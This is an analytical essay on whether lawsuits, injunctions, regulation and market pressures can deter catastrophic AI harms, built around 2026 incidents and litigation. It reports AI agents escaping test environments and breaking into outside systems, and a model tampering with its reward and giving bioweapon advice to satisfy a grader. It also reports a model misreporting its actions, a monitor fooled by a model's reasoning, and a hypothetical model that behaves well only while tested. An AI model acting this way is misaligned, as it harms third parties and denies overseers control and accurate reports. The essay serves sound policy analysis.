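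Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* opens with the attack on Hugging Face and then lists later incidents, including an attempt to hack the University of New Mexico's digital library, unauthorised access to an Australian health database and a false report to Philadelphia's police. The plaintiffs present these as harm that is already happening, which should help them answer the objection that they are asking a judge to act on speculation. Their lawyer, the former New Jersey attorney general Matthew Platkin, argues in a press release reprinted in Orlando Advocate's *Coalition of Nonprofits Files Landmark Lawsuit to Stop Development of Advanced AI* that knowingly developing systems with catastrophic risks is itself a public nuisance.

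The complaint quotes a warning in Anthropic's share-sale filing, as amended two days earlier, that the harm from a catastrophic AI incident could be too great for the whole insurance industry to cover. The warning appears alongside Amodei's estimate of a 25% chance that the future of AI goes "really, really badly". The plaintiffs use the warning as an admission of how dangerous the technology is. It could also help them get an injunction. Courts are more willing to issue one when money could not repair the harm afterwards, and a company that tells investors the harm it could cause may be uninsurable has gone some way towards conceding that. The company's inability to pay, which limits what victims get in a damages case, would then be an argument for stopping the company before the harm happens.

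The plaintiffs face several hurdles. To sue under the Unfair Competition Law, they must have lost their own money or property. Boston 25 News' *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* reports that they claim to have diverted resources from other planned work to deal with the threat. California's Supreme Court accepted a similar argument from a doctors' association in 2023. A judge would also need a way to tell whether one model is "more capable" than another, but a new model can be better at programming and no better at biology. Judges have sometimes refused to use the law to settle complicated economic questions that they think belong to the legislature, and a freeze on the country's leading AI companies would raise a very large one.

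An injunction would work against risks that damages can't address, including extinction, because it doesn't depend on anyone collecting money afterwards. It would also bind five competitors at once. CBS News' *Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI developers can't control their own tech* reports that Altman, Amodei and Musk all voiced support in October for an industry-wide slowdown, and an injunction would remove each one's fear of slowing down alone. It would not bind developers in other countries, such as China. It would also stop careful and reckless developers alike, whereas a fee or a damages award could distinguish between them.

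The case is at an early stage. Meta declined to comment on the day of filing, and the other companies did not immediately respond. Press coverage has so far reported no ruling and no formal answer from any of the companies.

State governments are asking for narrower orders. Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026 over harm to children and other users. In September it asked the judge to bar the company from developing new models without outside oversight. The motion was still pending in November, according to Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division*. Eight other states sued in October, seeking penalties and an order against self-improving models unless OpenAI can ensure they share human values. After Florida's motion, OpenAI said it had paused training its most capable models until it had more safeguards. The pause is weak evidence that the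 motion had any effect, because the company was also dealing with break-ins by its agents at the time.

### Safety rules

A legislature could instead tell developers which precautions to take and check that they take them. *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell, 1984) explains when this is better than liability. Liability has the advantage where companies know more than officials about the risks of their work and how to reduce them. It also costs less to run, because courts get involved only when harm occurs. Regulation has the advantage where companies could not pay for the harm they might cause or would often escape a lawsuit.

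If a court sets due care at $2 billion, the $100 billion company ignores the standard, because it could not pay for the full harm, so being negligent costs it less than taking care. A regulator that can refuse permission to train can require the same $2 billion, and the company will spend it if it values the project at more than that. On the cost curve, this spending cuts the chance of disaster from 1% to 0.27% and expected harm from $100 billion to $27 billion.

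The regulator must also know what to require. If it orders $2 billion of precautions that don't work, the company spends the money without reducing the risk. In a companion paper the same year, Shavell found that combining regulation and liability can be better than using either alone, with rules setting a minimum and liability giving companies a reason to exceed it. On the cost curve, a company with $1 trillion at stake would spend $3.0 billion under strict liability with or without a $2 billion requirement, while the poorer company would spend only the required $2 billion.

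In 2024 van der Merwe and colleagues and Weil debated whether regulation or tort law should lead. Van der Merwe and colleagues would choose regulation if they had to choose one, and would use tort law to fill the gaps until Congress acts. They point out that judges sometimes limit liability for very large harms because they consider "enormous" damages unfair, so a company may owe too little even when it could pay more. Claims can also take years or decades to reach judgment. Harms such as election interference don't fit a tort claim because they are hard to frame as injury to a particular person or their property. They accept, though, that courts adapt to new technology more easily than written rules do, and that an industry would find it harder to capture judges in fifty states than one agency.

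Weil wants liability at the centre of AI policy because he thinks regulators cannot yet know which rules would make AI safe. Officials can write effective rules for nuclear plants because engineers know how to make the plants safe, but nobody yet knows how to do that for an arbitrarily capable AI system. Weil believes that no rules would ensure safety short of a global ban on systems above some level of capability. Strict liability leaves the problem to the companies, which have most of the expertise, and rewards them for finding precautions that regulators don't know about. In his interview with Filan, he gives the example of a company that thinks a release carries a one in a million chance of extinction. He wants the company to wait six months for better tools to inspect the model, which a list of required tests might not make it do.

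The dispute depends largely on whether near-miss damages work. Weil agrees that ordinary damages can't deter the largest harms, so he needs near-miss damages, or something like them, to answer van der Merwe and colleagues. If the awards would be too large to collect, or if courts won't allow them, companies' inability to pay favours regulation for those harms, even if the companies understand the technology much better than regulators do. The case for liability is much stronger for harms that companies can pay for.

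Weil accepts a role for regulation where liability clearly fails. One example is a developer that publishes a model's inner workings, after which foreign laboratories learn from them and pressure rivals to take more risks. No court would hold the first developer liable for what the rivals did. Another is a foreign government stealing a model, which a company may be unable to prevent no matter how much it would owe. For theft, he suggests security rules and direct government help. He also concedes that a company could move its work to a country that doesn't enforce American judgments, and that a treaty to prevent this may not be feasible.

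Congress had not regulated frontier AI by November 2026, though Boston 25 News reports that this could change now that Democrats have won control. Weil asks that any such law include a savings clause, which preserves tort claims alongside the new rules. Van der Merwe and colleagues advise legislators to be careful about letting companies escape liability by following the rules.

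## How far liability for smaller harms can still make developers adopt safer methods

Liability for harms a developer can pay for might also make larger disasters less likely, if developers prevent small accidents with the same methods that would prevent large ones. The size of that effect depends on how many safety methods work against both, and other pressures on developers may matter as much as having to pay damages.

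### What a proven method is worth to a developer

Suppose researchers have proved that a new method makes a disaster less likely. A developer moved only by liability adopts it if

c < Δp × min(h, y)

where c is the method's cost, Δp is the drop in the probability of the disaster, h is the harm and y is what the developer can lose.

If a safer method cuts the chance of a $10 trillion harm by one percentage point, it is worth $100 billion to society. It is worth $17.5 billion to a company with $1.75 trillion at stake, $1 billion to one with $100 billion, and $20 million to one with $2 billion. If the method cost $5 billion, it would be worth twenty times its price to society, but only the richest of these companies would buy it. The other two would refuse even if better research fully convinced them that it works, because nearly all the harm it prevents would fall on other people.

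The poorest developers therefore have the least reason to adopt a safer method, at least when it costs every company the same. But some costs grow with the company. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that the company's new monitoring system uses computing power equal to roughly 20% of what the monitored models use. At that rate, a developer whose monitored models use $10 billion of computing a year would pay $2 billion for monitoring. With $1.75 trillion at stake, it would pay that to cut its yearly chance of ruin by 0.11 percentage points. A $100 billion company with the same bill would want a cut of 2 points. If it used a tenth as much computing, it would pay only $200 million and want a cut of 0.2 points.

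A developer can gain more from adopting a proven method under negligence than under strict liability, because a court may treat a well-established method as due care. Suppose the method cuts the chance of disaster from 2% to 1%. Under strict liability, adopting it saves the $100 billion company $1 billion on average. Under negligence, the company would owe nothing after adopting it, so it saves $2 billion. That is still a fiftieth of the method's value to society.

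### When one precaution prevents both small and large harms

The precautions developers take seldom protect against only one kind of disaster. A sealed test environment that stops an AI agent from breaking into one company's servers also makes it harder for thousands of agents to break into everyone's. If liability for ordinary accidents gives a developer enough reason to build that environment, it will already be in place when the larger danger arises. This is the best argument that liability can reduce the risk of harms too large for any company to pay for.

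The argument can be tested on the $100 billion company from the original model, which has a 0.02e^(−x) chance of causing a $10 trillion disaster after spending x billion dollars on care. Now add a $100 billion accident, which the company could just pay for, with a chance of 0.2e^(−x). The accident is ten times as likely as the disaster, and the same care prevents both. The company minimises

x + 0.02e^(−x) × 100 + 0.2e^(−x) × 100 = x + 22e^(−x)

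which is smallest when e^x = 22, or x of about 3.1. It spends $3.1 billion instead of $690 million, and the chance of disaster falls to about 0.09%, against 1% without the accident. The best level of care for society would be $5.4 billion, which leaves a chance of 0.009%. Liability for the accident has removed about nine-tenths of the remaining risk of disaster, and no court had to estimate that risk, as it would to award damages for a near miss.

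The gain shrinks quickly if the accidents cause less damage. If the accident costs $10 billion instead of $100 billion, the company spends $1.4 billion and the chance of disaster is 0.5%. With a $1 billion accident the chance is 0.9%, hardly better than with no accident at all. The gain also shrinks if victims don't claim. If the company expected to pay for only one $100 billion accident in ten, it would again spend $1.4 billion. Business Today's *OpenAI faces lawsuit over Hugging Face system breach incident* reports that Hugging Face, the main victim of the attack by OpenAI's agents, worked with OpenAI to resolve the breach and has no part in the suit that an advocacy group filed over it.

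The larger assumption is that the same care works equally well against both harms. Suppose instead that a dollar spent on preventing the accident does less to prevent the disaster than a dollar spent on the disaster directly, and that the company can also buy precautions that work only against the disaster.

| What a dollar spent against the accident is worth against the disaster | Total care ($bn) | Chance of disaster | Expected harm from disaster ($bn) |
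|---|---|---|---|
| One dollar | 3.1 | 0.09% | 9 |
| 50 cents | 3.2 | 0.4% | 40 |
| 20 cents | 3.3 | 1% | 100 |
| Nothing | 3.7 | 1% | 100 |

If a dollar spent on preventing the accident protects against the disaster only as much as 20 cents spent on it directly, the gain has already disappeared. The company spends $3.2 billion on preventing the accident, which is equivalent to spending about $640 million directly against the disaster. It would have spent $690 million against the disaster anyway, so it cuts its separate spending to about $50 million, and the chance of disaster stays the same.

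The company spends more on safety in the last row than in the first, but its risk of disaster is eleven times as high. A large safety budget is therefore poor evidence that a developer has reduced the risk of catastrophe, unless outsiders can see what the money is spent on.

### Which AI risks share their precautions

Break-ins by AI agents seem to belong near the top of that table. Developers train models partly by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for completing tasks, and a model sometimes finds a way to collect the reward without doing the task. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a model that the company deliberately trained on 80 real training environments in which models had cheated or could have. In simulations, this model broke out of its test environment and attacked other organisations' systems. It also tampered with its own reward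 and, to satisfy a grader, gave advice on building bioweapons. The same model before this training and several of Anthropic's public models behaved less badly in the cybersecurity simulations.

Customers dislike a model that fakes its results, so developers have a commercial reason to fix this flaw, and fixing it appears to prevent some much worse behaviour. The evidence is limited because Anthropic was testing its own explanation of its own incidents, and another model simulated the consequences of every action. Anthropic also says that cheating in training is not the only cause of misbehaviour.

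Security is another shared precaution. A developer whose model is stolen loses its most valuable product, so it has reason to protect the model even if it expects no lawsuit. The same security measures stop a thief who wants to use the model as a weapon.

Refusing dangerous requests works less evenly, because refusals that stop most everyday misuse may do much less against a patient attacker. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra, the company's most capable released model, refused 91.5% of prohibited requests in tests with prompts designed to get around its safeguards, compared with 59% for an earlier model. A petty criminal may give up after one refusal. But if each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, someone who tried ten times would succeed at least once about 59% of the time. OpenAI has other defences behind the refusals, so the real figure should be lower.

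Some dangers would produce no small accidents. A model that understood it was being tested, and had aims its developer would want to correct, could behave well until it was able to do great harm. Nobody would sue over it in the meantime, so liability would give the developer no reason to look for the problem. The precautions that might reveal it, such as ways to read a model's internal workings or tests that the model cannot recognise as tests, do little to protect a developer from ordinary lawsuits.

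The 2026 incidents did not involve a model of this kind. Anthropic found no sign that its models had goals beyond the task they were given or tried to evade oversight. But its testing before release had given no warning of misbehaviour this serious, and the company says that building tests that represent how a model behaves in real use is an unsolved research problem. One of its newer monitors would have missed the worst incident, because the model's reasoning led the monitor to treat the incident as a simulation. A model that planned to deceive a monitor should get past it even more easily.

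Engineered pathogens also belong near the bottom of the table. Blocking questions about making viruses prevents few of the thefts and outages that lead to lawsuits, so liability for those smaller harms gives developers little reason to do it.

### Pressures other than damages

After an incident, customers can leave long before a court rules. Anthropic's share-sale filing warns that a serious incident at any frontier developer could damage the whole industry's reputation, according to Mint's *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. This shared risk gives developers a reason to watch one another, but it also means a careful company gets only part of the benefit of its own care.

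So far customers seem to have punished developers very little. Anthropic disclosed on 30 July 2026 that its models had broken into real computer systems. Its revenue for the quarter that included the disclosure was $16.8 billion, up 45% from the previous quarter. thezvi thought this growth was disappointing and blamed the quality of Anthropic's models compared with its rivals'. Many Americans still distrust AI developers, however. The National Law Review cites a Pew survey in which 59% had little or no confidence in companies to develop AI responsibly, and expects this distrust to count against developers in jury trials.

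Customers also press hardest for safety in the products they use. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that "when we ship it to users, we have an extremely high bar" (Israel National News, *OpenAI scraps new AI model release over safety standards*). Jain added that OpenAI wants development inside the company to be safe too. But the Hugging Face attack began in an internal test, and OpenAI later concluded that the safeguards on its public products at the time would have prevented it. Anthropic reached a similar conclusion about its three main incidents. Both companies had deliberately reduced the safeguards to measure what the models could do. So effective methods already protected paying customers, while the tests put third parties at risk.

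Owners can lose far more from a falling share price than from a court award, though the share price does not account for extinction. Hindustan Times reports that on the day Anthropic's shares began trading, Amodei promised that the company would take as long as it needed to be confident in its systems and would not bend to business or political pressure. Investors also push against such caution. David Hsu, a professor at the Wharton business school, told CBS News that Anthropic was asking investors "to fund a race to more autonomous AI". Shareholders can sue directors on the company's behalf for failing to supervise a danger, and The National Law Review expects more such claims over AI. These suits recover the company's losses but do not cover harm to everybody else.

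The head of a $2 billion developer has as much reason to fear prison as the head of a $2 trillion one, which makes criminal law an attractive answer to the judgment-proof problem. But serious crimes usually require proof of what a person knew or intended. California's computer-crime statute, on which the advocacy group's suit against OpenAI relies, punishes someone who knowingly enters a system without permission, so a prosecutor would have to prove knowledge. An engineer who left a test badly sealed may not have known about the entry until afterwards.

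A licensing system would let a government stop a developer's income without proving that anyone had been hurt. The United States has no licence for training frontier models. The closest equivalent may be an order of 12 June 2026 by which the federal government suspended Anthropic's two most powerful models, according to *The Trillion-Dollar Pause* by the newsletter writer itbb. One newsletter is thin evidence for how such a power works in practice, but at its October rate of revenue, Anthropic would lose nearly $7 billion if it had to stop all sales for a month. itbb distinguishes such an order from a pause on building the next model, where some of the largest risks may arise.

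Employees often see a danger before customers or courts do, and frontier developers would struggle to replace their best researchers. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) quotes a source as saying that there was "a lot of real concern internally" among researchers after the summer's incidents. Many Anthropic employees and some of its senior leaders signed a letter calling for developers to coordinate on the pace of AI. But employees' shares give them a reason to want an early release, so they could push for more caution or less.

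### What OpenAI and Anthropic paused in 2026

Immediately after the Hugging Face attack in July, OpenAI stopped running its frontier models in research projects where they could execute code or use internet-connected tools. On 7 August it slowed work on Astra, which had played no part in the attack, because tests suggested that the model might be able to carry out critical cyberattacks. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) describes this as possibly the first time a frontier developer had committed to slowing one of its models over cyber concerns. OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August.

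Anthropic paused outside cybersecurity tests of unreleased models, briefly paused its own tests, and stopped its riskier reinforcement learning for several weeks. It told Axios that it wanted time to deploy real-time monitoring and strengthen its sealed test environments (*Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions*, 2026). It had taken its most expensive measures in April, before the July disclosures, because it was worried about attackers and about flaws it had found in its own training. It froze changes to its training environments for about a month, moved roughly 150 product engineers to security and related work, and paused most new product features.

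OpenAI had to pause training again after one of its research agents got onto the internet on 20 September. Training resumed on 1 October, after 11 days in which test agents found previously unknown ways out of the company's research environments, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. On 28 September OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for release in October. In tests, the model had exceeded its instructions and sometimes misreported what it had done. Jain spoke of a "trade-off" in anything to do with safety (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*).

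No court had ordered any of this. The advocacy group, Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology, sued on about 29 September, when *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack* (Lotz, 2026) was published. California did not sue until 16 November. Florida's request for an order against OpenAI cites events of 27 September, a week after the second pause began. The companies' explanations in August covered monitoring, security and their models' behaviour, and did not mention damages.

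The timing alone does not show that liability was irrelevant, since deterrence is supposed to work before anyone sues. A company would also be unwise to write that it had paused because it feared a lawsuit, because its safety records become exhibits in court, as The National Law Review points out. The publication's *OpenAI Sued for AI Agent Hacks* (2026) reports that OpenAI has already answered the advocacy group's suit by saying that it slowed development and held back a model. Under a negligence rule, that evidence of care could help the company's defense.

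But the likely legal bill for the incidents looks far too small to explain the pauses. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* reports that California wants penalties of $2,500 per violation from each of two defendants. If each of the 80 incidents the state alleges counted as one violation, the defendants would together owe $400,000. If each of the roughly 17,600 actions that Hugging Face reconstructed counted separately, they would owe $88 million. OpenAI said that its new security standards alone had caused "great cost and delays". An injunction could cost it much more than the penalties, but so could a worse accident, the loss of its researchers or new regulation. Its executives may also simply have been alarmed. The pauses are therefore better evidence for these other pressures, taken together, than for the deterrent effect of damages.

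They also fit the shared-precautions argument, because break-ins that did modest damage led both companies to adopt protections that should work against larger ones. OpenAI's first repairs were not enough. In August the company said staff should halt a suspicious run if they could not rule out a serious breach within 30 minutes. California alleges that on 20 September the monitors detected the escape within minutes, but that the run continued for two more hours before human reviewers intervened.

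Most of the pauses came after something had already gone wrong, and GPT-6.1 Astra's faults were ones that users would notice. The August delay to Astra is the best sign that a developer might also stop for a danger that has not yet hurt anybody, since OpenAI acted on a test of what the model could do. But OpenAI made that decision less than a month after the Hugging Face attack became public. In February, when there had been no such attack, Anthropic withdrew its earlier promise to pause if its models became more powerful than it could control.
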